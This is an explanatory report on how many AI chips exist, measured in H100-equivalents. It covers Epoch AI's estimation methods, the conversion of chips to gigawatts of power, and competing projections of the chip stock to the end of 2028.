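# How many AI chips the world will have by 2028, and what limits their number

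## How AI chips are counted, and how many there are now

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, mostly multiplications and additions done many at a time. The main families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. Companies use AI chips for training, the long computation that produces a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model each time someone uses it. Both use the same chips, so the total computing power of the world's AI chips limits how large new models can be and how many people can use them.

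Few chip companies publish how many they sell. The fullest public estimates are in *AI Chip Sales*, a database that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from company accounts, official statements and press reports. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the chips sold up to the end of 2025 had the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia GPU that AI companies used most in 2023 and 2024. Growth figures from later in 2026 imply a total equivalent to about 42 million H100s by the end of September 2026.

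### From wafer to running server

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips but do not manufacture them. They send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. TSMC starts from a wafer, a thin disc of silicon typically 300 mm across. The silicon must be extremely pure and smooth because defects reduce the share of chips that work, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. TSMC prints circuits on the wafer and cuts it into logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating.

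A logic die needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so it uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make by stacking memory chips. TSMC mounts the stacks beside the logic dies on one silicon base, a step called advanced packaging (TSMC's method is CoWoS). Nvidia or a server maker such as Dell then builds the packages into servers with ordinary processors, power supplies and network links. An H100 server usually holds eight GPUs, while Blackwell, the next generation, comes mostly in racks of 72 GPUs. Finally, the data centre operator connects the servers to power, cooling and each other.

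Months can pass between the first of these steps and the last, and analysts count chips at different points. Some work from TSMC's packaging output. Epoch AI tries to count chips at delivery, when they are ready to install but not necessarily running.

### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in power that a plain count is of little use. One B300, the Blackwell model that made up most of the computing power Nvidia sold in late 2025, can perform as many operations per second as 17 H20s, the weakened model that Nvidia designed for China. Epoch AI's database therefore converts every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e):

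H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of one H100)

The H100's own figure is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many, so a million TPUv7s make 2.3 million H100e. The ratios for other common chips, from the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's data, run from less than a sixth to more than two and a half:

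| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | Rated power of the chip (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 | 400 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 | 400 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1.00 | 700 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.53 | 1,200 |
| B300 | Nvidia | 2.53 | 1,400 |
| TPU v6e | Google | 0.93 | 380 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 | 500 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 | 750 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.77 | 700 |

"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers, meaning how many bits are used for each one. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because AI companies now use that format widely for inference, and the leading laboratories use it for training too. For most pairs of chips, another format would give about the same ratio of speeds. But the conversion doesn't count extra speed at 4 bits, a format some companies have begun to use.

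The formula does not include memory. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and the H100 has 80, but each counts as one H100e. The B300 gets the same score as its predecessor, the B200, although it has about 100 gigabytes more memory, draws more power and costs perhaps a fifth more. The formula also leaves out the links between chips, which matter when a model is too large to fit on one chip. It uses the peak speed from the specification sheet, but a chip performs fewer operations than that when it has to wait for data from its memory or from a neighbouring chip. Software also affects how close to its peak a chip can run.

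Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where the speed of calculation is usually the bottleneck. Inference depends more on moving data. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) proposed an index that adds memory and communication between chips to raw speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks with tools) grew 4.6-fold over a year in which 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. A count in H100e therefore understates growth in the number of AI agents the world can run. But H100e is still the only unit in which public estimates cover all the major designers over several years.

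### How Epoch AI estimates sales

Nvidia is the largest seller of AI chips and the best documented. Its quarterly accounts separate "compute" revenue, which is nearly all AI chips and servers, from networking equipment. Compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later. Epoch AI divides each quarter's revenue among chip models, based mainly on what Nvidia's managers tell investors about the mix. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to estimate how many chips were sold.

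For example, Nvidia reported about $11 billion of Blackwell revenue for the quarter to January 2025. Epoch AI assumes a price of $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200, the form in which Nvidia sold most of its early Blackwell chips. Dividing the revenue by the middle of that range gives roughly 300,000 chips. At 2.53 H100e each, they add about 750,000 H100e to the stock.

Price is the least reliable input when estimating chip counts from revenue. Buyers negotiate privately, large buyers get discounts, and some of Nvidia's revenue comes from server parts other than the chip. Reported H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000. Overestimating the price by 10% lowers the estimated count by about 10%.

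Nvidia has provided one good check on Epoch AI's estimates. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that up to October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. He gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because he was counting logic dies, and each Blackwell package contains two. Epoch AI's model yields 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Measured in H100e, its total is about 7 per cent below Huang's, which is close for an estimate of this kind. But the match is not entirely independent evidence, because in January 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error in its code, found that the corrected model produced more Hoppers than Nvidia had disclosed, and raised its price assumptions slightly to compensate.

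Estimating the number of TPUs takes more steps. Google buys most of them from Broadcom, a chip designer that handles their physical design and orders their production from TSMC. Broadcom reported about $20 billion in revenue from AI semiconductors in 2025, and its managers have put the share from custom accelerators at 65 to 70 per cent. Epoch AI subtracts what it thinks other customers paid, which leaves $11 billion to $13 billion for Google. Converting this into a number of chips requires a price per TPU. There is no list price, so Epoch AI adds up what a TPU costs to make (logic die, HBM, packaging and other parts) and divides by one minus Broadcom's assumed profit margin of 50 to 65 per cent. This gives about $12,000 for a TPUv7. Two other estimates are close to that, but one research firm's is $8,000, which would mean 50 per cent more chips for the same money.

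Epoch AI also has to estimate how Google's TPUs are split between generations, and it relies largely on conversations with experts to do so. In January 2026 it revised that split and made smaller changes to the assumed margins. These changes raised the estimated computing power of Google's TPUs by 36 per cent, but the estimated number of units by only 5 per cent.

Amazon publishes no revenue figure for Trainium, so Epoch AI at first used satellite data and Amazon's statements to infer sales from two large data-centre sites that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. It estimated about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. The difference of 1.1 million chips is large for a count of Amazon's chips but has little effect on the world total, since it comes to about 0.7 million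 H100e, less than 4 per cent of everything sold by then.

The only figures for Huawei come from outside analysts, whose estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 Ascend chips. Epoch AI favors the higher estimate because the analysis behind it is the most detailed. Huawei has not published an 8-bit speed for its main chip, the 910C, so Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed. AMD combines its AI chips with ordinary server processors in its accounts, so the split has to be estimated from a few remarks by its managers.

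Most of the 90 per cent confidence intervals in the database extend a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The total should be somewhat more reliable than its parts, because Nvidia dominates it and Nvidia's figures are the best. The database leaves out gaming GPUs and several smaller programmes, including Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi and start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI believes that the missing AI chips make up less than a tenth of the world's AI computing power, but describes its research on this as limited.

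### The present stock and who designed it

The stock is the total computing power of all AI chips delivered so far, minus any since retired. Annual sales are the computing power of the chips delivered in one year. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100e, which implies sales of around 13 million H100e that year.

A lower figure for the same period, more than 15 million H100e, is still in circulation. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, released on 8 January 2026 according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The figure is lower mostly because Nvidia's accounts then ran only to late October 2025, so most of a very large fourth quarter was missing. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e that quarter, Google 976,000,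 AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Together they shipped 4.5 million, with almost two thirds from Nvidia and a little over a fifth from Google.

Nvidia's share of the whole stock is similar. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales up to the end of 2025 at over 13 million H100e. Nvidia had only about half of the stock by number of chips, because Google and Amazon have shipped many less powerful ones.

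Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65 per cent more than in the second. Their total computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100e, because the newer chips are more powerful. Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors also rose, to $16.7 billion in its fiscal third quarter, more than three times as much as a year earlier, and the company expected $21.7 billion in the next quarter, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that Broadcom also began shipping a new TPU generation, the 8i, and OpenAI's first chip in the fiscal third quarter. One doubling is weak evidence of a trend, because Google's shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were about the same as at the end of 2025, so nearly all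 of the year's growth came in a single quarter, when the product changed.

Epoch AI's method also gives a rough estimate of how many chips Nvidia sold in the quarter for which it reported revenue of $115.8 billion in November 2026. The estimate is about 2 million chips, or 5 million H100e. It assumes that data centres supplied nine tenths of the revenue, that compute made up 80 to 85 per cent of the data-centre part, as in recent years, and that the average chip had the same price and performance as a B300 in 2025. The true H100e figure may well be higher, since newer chips tend to offer more computing power per dollar.

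The whole stock at the end of September 2026 was probably about 42 million H100e. Sales up to September 2025 came to about 16 million, and multiplying that by Li's growth factor of 2.6 for the following year gives 42 million. Adding up quarterly sales gives the same total. Companies had bought about 20 million by the end of 2025. If quarterly sales then grew from 4.5 million in late 2025 at the rate Epoch AI measured for 2024 to 2026, companies bought about 22 million more in the first nine months of 2026, roughly as much computing power as in all earlier years together. At that pace, the stock would have reached nearly 50 million by early December. Both calculations of the September stock use the same sales data, so any error in the data affects both.

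### Why the measured growth rate fell

Two growth rates for quarterly sales are in use, and they lead to very different forecasts. In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted an exponential curve to the H100e sold in each quarter since the start of 2022 and found growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026 Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, put growth since 2024 at about 2.5 times a year. If sales grow by a factor *g* each year, they double every 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g* months, which is 7 months at the older rate and 9 at the newer.

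The growth rates differ mainly because the curves start at different dates. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, just as Nvidia was introducing the H100, and a rush to buy chips followed. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia sold about 77,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 and 450,000 in the last quarter of 2023, nearly six times as many. From there to the 2.96 million of late 2025, sales grew by an average of 2.6 times a year. A curve that starts in 2022 includes the 2023 jump, so it shows faster growth than one that starts in 2024. The database also includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024, which makes growth across that boundary look slightly faster than it was.

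The lower rate, 2.5 times a year, is the better guide to current conditions. It describes nearly three years of sales after the initial shock, and Nvidia's figures on their own support it. It is also slightly faster than the growth Epoch AI earlier found in the combined computing power of all existing Nvidia chips, which was about 2.3 times a year since 2019. Forecasts for 2028 depend heavily on which rate is used, because over two years quarterly sales would grow about elevenfold at 3.3 times a year and sixfold at 2.5.

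### Delivered, online and retired

A chip is added to the stock when it is delivered, but it does no work until it is online, meaning installed in a data centre and running. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 said it took weeks. The delay between sale and operation can be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale when it ships chips to a server maker, before any data centre has received them. Epoch AI assumes this delay lasts between half a quarter and two quarters.

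With sales growing this quickly, even a short delay between sale and use means that a large share of the chips sold are not yet online. Epoch AI calculates that of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were online if the lag was one quarter and about 12 million if it was two. Applying the same lags to the estimate of 42 million for September 2026 gives roughly 33 million or 26 million online. Those figures assume that buildings and power are ready when the chips arrive. A shortage of either would lengthen the lag but would not show up in sales data.

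Retirement affects the count much less. Epoch AI's database does not subtract retired chips, which probably last three to six years. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than three years old make up only 1 ÷ 2.5³ of it, or about 6 per cent. Scrapping all of them would change the total by less than the uncertainty that comes from Nvidia's prices. How long chips keep their value is a separate, more disputed question that affects the finances of the companies that buy them.

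### From H100e to gigawatts

Builders measure data centres by electrical capacity, in gigawatts (GW), so comparing limits on power with limits on chips requires converting between chips and gigawatts. The conversion starts from the chip's rated power, the most it can draw continuously, which is 700 watts for an H100. The rest of the server raises this to 1,275 watts per GPU, and network switches and other shared equipment bring it to about 1,450 in Epoch AI's model. This is the IT power, the demand of the computing equipment alone. Cooling and electrical losses in the building multiply it by between 1.1 and 1.7. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI estimates an AI data centre's total demand at about twice the rated power of its chips.

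OpenAI disclosed that it was using 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity powers 1.7 million H100e, with a range of 1.25 to 2.2 million, assuming that OpenAI's fleet has the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales. That is about 1.1 kW per H100e, or 0.9 million H100e per GW. A second calculation, from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing and the rental price of GPUs, gives 1.6 million H100e.

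OpenAI did not specify whether the 1.9 GW includes cooling. Epoch AI thinks the figure is nine times more likely to cover only IT power than to include cooling. In that case, a gigawatt of total data centre power, including cooling, supported closer to 0.8 million H100e in 2025. The number also depends on the type of chip. By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt of IT power runs about 750 H100e of Trainium2 or about 1,000 H100e of TPUs.

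According to Epoch AI, the chips counted worldwide in the January 2026 release would draw over 10 GW by themselves, which implies over 20 GW with servers and buildings. The 42 million H100e delivered by September 2026 would need roughly 40 to 50 GW, depending on how much more efficient the chips sold that year were than those of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the efficiency of leading chips has been improving by about 40 per cent a year. A gigawatt will therefore power considerably more H100e of new chips in 2028 than it did in 2025, so converting a forecast between gigawatts and H100e requires an assumption about which chips buyers will install.

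## Projections of the stock to the end of 2028

Most of the AI chips that will be in use at the end of 2028 have yet to be made. Forecasters have three ways of estimating how many there will be.

One way to project the stock is to extend the trend in sales. The forecaster assumes that annual sales will keep growing at their current rate, or at a lower one. This method needs only sales data, so it can't show whether factories and power supplies will keep up.

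Another way to project the stock is to start from factory capacity. The forecaster adds up the wafers, packaging lines and high-bandwidth memory that suppliers plan to have, finds which is scarcest, and works out how many chips it can supply. The projection's accuracy depends on the forecaster's guesses about which input is scarcest, how much of it will go to AI, and how much computing power designers will get out of each piece of silicon.

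Financial analysts tend to divide planned spending by cost. They assume that companies will spend what they have announced, that the equipment will arrive in the year they pay for it, and that the price of computing power will keep falling at about its past rate.

### Extending the trend

Companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, some 13 million of them in that year. If annual sales then grow by a factor of *g* each year, the total after three more years is:

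stock at the end of 2028 = 20 + 13 × (*g* + *g*² + *g*³) million H100e

Growth of 1.5 times a year gives a stock of about 110 million H100e at the end of 2028. Growth of 2 times a year gives about 200 million, and growth of 2.5 times, the rate since 2024, gives about 340 million.

Sales in 2026 have made the lowest of these figures unlikely. Companies bought about 22 million H100e in the first nine months. If quarterly sales keep growing at the same pace, companies will buy about 11 million more in the last three months. That would bring sales for the year to 33 million and the stock at the end of December to about 53 million.

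Adding up each designer's sales gives a slightly lower figure. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to October suggests sales of about 5 million H100e, and Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter. If AMD, Amazon and Huawei have together doubled their sales since late 2025, they add a little over 1 million. That makes about 8 million for the quarter, compared with 9 million from the trend. The total for 2026 may therefore be a couple of million too high, although the Nvidia estimate is probably low.

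With 2026 filled in, the stock at the end of 2028 is 53 + 33 × (*g* + *g*²) million H100e, where *g* is now the growth of annual sales in 2027 and 2028:

| Yearly growth in sales, 2027 and 2028 | Stock at end of 2028 (million H100e) | Online at end of 2028, after a lag of one or two quarters (million H100e) | Power needed by the whole stock (GW) | Power needed by chips sold in 2028 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
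| None | 120 | 110 or 100 | 105 | 20 |
| 1.5 times | 175 | 155 or 135 | 140 | 44 |
| 2 times | 250 | 210 or 175 | 185 | 78 |
| 2.5 times | 340 | 270 or 215 | 245 | 120 |

The projection that assumes a growth rate of 2.5 has barely changed, because 2026 sales grew at about that rate. The projection that assumes 1.5 has risen from 110 million to 175 million. For the stock to be only 110 million at the end of 2028, companies would have to buy less computing power in each of the next two years than they did in 2026.

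The delay between delivery and operation matters most when growth is fast. With growth of 2.5 times a year, about a third of the computing power sold in 2028 would arrive in the last quarter. That is roughly 70 million H100e, more than the world had at the end of 2026. Little of it would be running by the end of the year.

### Converting the scenarios to gigawatts

The power figures, which include servers and cooling, start from about 1.25 kW per H100e for all chips sold by the end of 2025, or 25 GW in total. Chips sold in 2026 need roughly 1 kW per H100e. The improvement is modest because most of Nvidia's sales still came from the Blackwell generation. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's accounts to July included no revenue from Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. If efficiency then improves by 30 per cent a year, new chips will need about 0.77 kW per H100e in 2027 and 0.59 kW in 2028.

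The assumed improvement in efficiency of 30 per cent a year is lower than the 40 per cent that Epoch AI gives for leading chips. But Epoch AI also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years for the same trend, which is equivalent to 29 per cent a year, and the chips' specifications fit the lower number better. Between the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of 2024, Nvidia roughly tripled its chips' operations per watt, an improvement of about 30 per cent a year. Assuming 40 per cent instead would reduce the power needed by the stock in the three growth scenarios by only 6 to 9 per cent.

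Chips sold in 2026 need about 33 GW of power. If sales double each year, the chips sold in 2028 will need 78 GW. Suppliers of chips, buildings and electricity would then all have to deliver more than twice as much in 2028 as in 2026. If sales instead grow 2.5 times each year, they would have to deliver nearly four times as much.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) is the most detailed public forecast based on factory capacity. It projects that the stock will grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The forecast is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project released in April 2025. Its estimates of chip production do not depend on the scenario's more dramatic predictions, apart from a small allowance in 2027 for AI systems helping to design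 chips.

Dean obtained this growth rate by multiplying two others. He expected each square millimetre of chip to become 1.35 times as powerful each year, and the total area of AI chips to grow by a factor of 1.65 each year.

Epoch AI had measured the historical trend of 1.35 times a year, and Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected a Rubin GPU to perform six times as many operations per second as an H100, but with about 2.4 times as much silicon. Performance per unit of area would therefore grow 2.5 times over three years, or about 1.35 times a year.

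Dean based the 1.65 on packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which he took to be the scarcest inputs. Capacity for both had reportedly grown 2.5 times from 2023 to 2024. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 1.6 times a year through 2026, and the memory maker SK Hynix projected similar growth in demand. Dean thought that capacity for both would grow faster than that, doubling each year. He then divided by 1.2, because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make and more of them fail, which gave about 1.65.

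His forecasts for stock and power can be compared with estimates of what has happened since:

| End of year | Dean's stock (million H100e) | Estimated stock (million H100e) | Dean's power (GW) | Estimated power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| 2026 | 40 | 53 | 29 | 58 |
| 2027 | 100 | – | 62 | – |

Dean's figure for the end of 2025 was only a tenth too low, but this was partly luck. He thought the world already had 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 7 million. He started too high and expected too little growth, so the errors partly cancelled. By 2026 they no longer did, and the stock passed his year-end figure of 40 million before the end of September. Sales would now need to grow by a factor of only about 1.5 in 2027 for the stock to reach 100 million on his schedule.

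Dean's power estimates were much less accurate. He expected data centres to need 0.75 kW per H100e in 2025 and 0.55 kW in 2027, but a B300, Nvidia's main chip in late 2025, needs about 1.1 kW per H100e once servers and cooling are included. As a result, the chips delivered by the end of 2026 will need nearly as much power as Dean expected for the end of 2027. He also forecast AI data-centre spending of $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, but Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the annual rate was already approaching $1 trillion.

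Dean also judged that wafers would not limit AI chips before 2028. AI chips had used at most 3 per cent of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm production lines in 2023, and some of those lines had been running at as little as 70 per cent of capacity. He calculated that even if production doubled every year, AI chips would take up no more than about 40 per cent of the lines by 2027.

That now looks doubtful. AI chips brought in about a third of TSMC's revenue by July 2026, according to *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* (Morgan, 2026). Their share of the 5 nm and 3 nm lines could well be higher, because total revenue includes older generations that AI chips seldom use. It could also be lower, because AI chip customers pay TSMC for packaging as well as wafers. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, already counted logic chips among the three main bottlenecks, with memory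 and power, in an early 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

Dean expected a wafer shortage after 2027 to slow the yearly growth in chip area from a factor of 1.65 to about 1.25. With chips still improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, sales would then grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year. Extending his table by one year at that rate gives a stock of 200 million H100e at the end of 2028. If sales instead start from their actual 2026 level, double in 2027 and grow by a factor of 1.7 in 2028, the stock would reach about 230 million.

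### Dividing spending by cost

In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI used spending to estimate how much the world's computing capacity would grow that year. Hyperscalers had been raising their capital expenditure by about 70 per cent a year and had announced similar growth for 2026, while AI chips had historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. Together these rates imply that capacity would grow about 2.2 times (1.7 × 1.3). He widened this to a range of 2 to 3 times, partly because the stock had tripled in 2025 on the same growth in spending. Growth in that range from 20 million H100e would give 40 to 60 million at the end of 2026, which includes the likely outcome of about 53 million.

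If spending keeps growing by 70 per cent a year and cost-effectiveness by 30 per cent, sales will multiply by 2.2 each year and the stock will reach about 285 million H100e at the end of 2028. If spending stays at its 2026 level, better chips alone will raise sales by 30 per cent a year, and the stock will reach about 150 million. Companies would have to increase spending by about 54 per cent a year to double sales annually, and by 92 per cent a year to multiply them by 2.5.

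These spending requirements would be lower if cost-effectiveness improved faster than 30 per cent a year, as it seems to have done recently. Sales grew about 2.5 times a year while hyperscalers' spending grew only 1.7 times. One reason may be the spread of chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, in the last quarter of 2025 a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought nearly six times as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s, and a dollar spent on Amazon's Trainium2 bought over four times as much. Both companies pay their suppliers directly and so avoid Nvidia's profit margin. But the shift to cheaper chips can lower the average cost only until the shift is complete.

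Gigawatts are an easier unit than H100e for this method because the cost of a gigawatt changes less between chip generations. Epoch AI finds that the watts consumed per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat, since energy efficiency and cost-effectiveness have improved at about the same pace. It estimates that Amazon's data centre for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of 1.1 GW, the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a capital cost of $35 billion, or $32 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $1 trillion buys 31 GW, close to the 33 GW that the chips sold in 2026 need.

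The match is closer than it should be, because one trillion dollars is an annual rate that companies were only approaching in 2026, and they spend part of the money on equipment for later years. Still, at $32 billion per gigawatt, the chips sold in 2028 and their data centres would cost very roughly $1.4 trillion if sales grow by a factor of 1.5 each year, $2.5 trillion if they double each year and $3.9 trillion if they grow by a factor of 2.5.

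### Other forecasts

In October 2025, *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, showed a median estimate of 64.8 million H100e from three forecasters. This is almost certainly too low. If sales in early 2027 only match those of late 2026, the total delivered will pass 65 million around the end of March 2027, nine months before the date in the question. Even if chips take two quarters to come online, the number online would pass 65 million before 2028. The median of three forecasts is also weak evidence, and the forecasters made these before a year in which the stock more than doubled.

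Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2026 scenario about Europe's position in AI, puts the world's AI data-centre capacity at about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 and about 370 GW by 2031. It starts from the AI Futures Project's earlier estimate of 435 GW by 2030 and lowers it, mainly because of an expected shortage of the lithography machines that print advanced chips. It puts growth at 3.4 times a year historically and around 2.2 times now, and projects a fall to 1.25 times by 2031.

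If the stock starts at 30 GW, grows 2.2-fold in the first year and slows evenly to 1.25-fold growth in the fifth, it reaches about 375 GW after five years. It would be about 66 GW at the end of 2026, 126 GW at the end of 2027 and 209 GW at the end of 2028. If "by 2031" means the end of that year, growth is slower and the stock at the end of 2028 is nearer 150 GW. On either reading, the forecast falls between the scenarios in which sales grow 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold a year.

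Patel estimated that the United States would add about 20 GW of capacity in 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If the same share holds for 2026, Patel's figure implies about 28 GW worldwide. Sales data give a similar answer. Assuming chips come online one quarter after they are sold, those that came online in 2026 were sold between October 2025 and September 2026. They total about 26 million H100e and, at roughly 1 kW each, need about 26 GW. The comparison is a useful check on the conversion to gigawatts because SemiAnalysis follows data-centre construction as well as chips.

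### Why forecasts can seem to disagree

Growth rates differ depending on the unit used. Suppose that sales in H100e double each year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of a single chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. At that pace, the number of chips sold would rise by 25 per cent a year. The power they need and spending on them would each rise by 54 per cent a year if efficiency and cost-effectiveness both improve by 30 per cent a year. A packaging company planning for 25 per cent more chips and an AI company expecting twice the computing power could therefore be describing the same year. The number of AI agents that the chips can run would grow faster still, since capacity for that work has recently grown much faster than 8-bit computing power.

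Forecasts in gigawatts also differ in whether they include the power used by servers and buildings, so two forecasts of the same number of chips can differ by a factor of two. Leaving out chips that are waiting for installation has a smaller effect, but one that grows with sales.

Dollar figures cause the most confusion, because a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year to rent but, judging by New Carlisle, about $32 billion to build. Patel's interviewer pointed out that the $600 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026 would rent close to 50 GW for a year, and asked where all that capacity was. At the building cost, $600 billion buys about 19 GW. Patel added that some of the money is for capacity that will arrive in later years, while part of what comes online in 2026 was paid for in 2025.

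### The case for a slowdown

Epoch AI found some evidence in sales data that growth has weakened further since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull while customers waited for Rubin. The stronger arguments for a slowdown concern the time and money that further growth would need.

Bigger projects require companies to order equipment further ahead. Patel said that a large part of Google's planned capital expenditure of about $180 billion in 2026 goes on deposits for gas turbines due in 2028 and 2029. He said that other parts pay for data centres opening in 2027 and for down payments on electricity contracts. When growth is fast, orders placed years ahead must be much larger than present needs. If sales grow 2.5 times a year and efficiency improves by 30 per cent a year, the power that new chips need grows 1.9 times a year. A company ordering equipment two years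 ahead must then order 3.7 times what it installs today, and one ordering three years ahead must order seven times as much. If demand turns out lower, it will have paid for equipment it can't use. Cautious companies will therefore order less, which will make some of the growth impossible even if demand is strong.

Growth slows while lead times are getting longer, but long lead times do not slow it by themselves if everyone orders early enough. Suppose orders grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, but the wait for delivery lengthens by six months every year. Orders placed a year apart would then arrive a year and a half apart, and deliveries would grow by a factor of only 1.8 a year while the wait kept lengthening. This would lower sales in 2028 from the top of the range to a little below the middle.

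Josh You's argument about money, in the same Epoch AI essay from May 2026, begins with OpenAI, whose computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's. It could do so because OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15 to 20 per cent of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025, which left them room to take a larger share. In the essay's illustration, two leading companies start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and quadruple theirs each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five years.

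Once the leading AI companies can no longer increase their share of the industry's computing power, their own can keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry's does. Chips are not getting cheaper fast enough for that, so capital expenditure would have to more than double every year. Josh You put AI spending at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and spending in 2026 already equals almost 1 per cent of world output and 3 per cent of the US economy. He concluded that doubling spending from that level would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

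This is a strong argument against growth of four times a year, but a weaker one against growth of 2 or 2.5 times. Even the slower growth would be expensive. In the fastest scenario, the $3.9 trillion for 2028 would be close to 4 per cent of world output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, hyperscalers' capital expenditure was already on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. You also did not expect computing power to stop growing at any particular date, since companies can add to the stock with a flat budget.

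### The case for continued growth

Demand has given suppliers good reason to expand. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI has also forecast data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If that means about 12 GW, its power capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, and its computing power would grow faster.

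Prices suggest that customers want more computing power than they can get. Hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, You reported, although they normally fall as chips age. Patel had seen AI companies sign two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, although an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that the amount of text users ask AI models to process and produce appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to handle it.

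High demand can't increase chip production within a few months, but it makes suppliers more willing to pay for new factories and makes it safer for data-centre companies to order equipment years ahead. Companies that put down deposits in 2026 for turbines arriving in 2028 and 2029 have already dealt with part of the lead-time problem for those years.

Spending on chips has also grown faster than the 70 per cent a year in You's calculation. In the results Nvidia published in August 2026, its data-centre revenue was 117 per cent higher than a year earlier, although supply remained a concern (Kelly, 2026, *‘Now, compute is revenue’*). If each dollar bought 30 per cent more computing power than a year earlier, Nvidia's sales in H100e were about 2.8 times as high. Broadcom expects its revenue from AI chips to double in 2027, which would mean 2.6 times as much computing power on the same assumption.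 These two companies sell most of the world's AI computing power, so a sharp slowdown in 2027 would require Broadcom to miss its forecast or Nvidia's growth to fall steeply.

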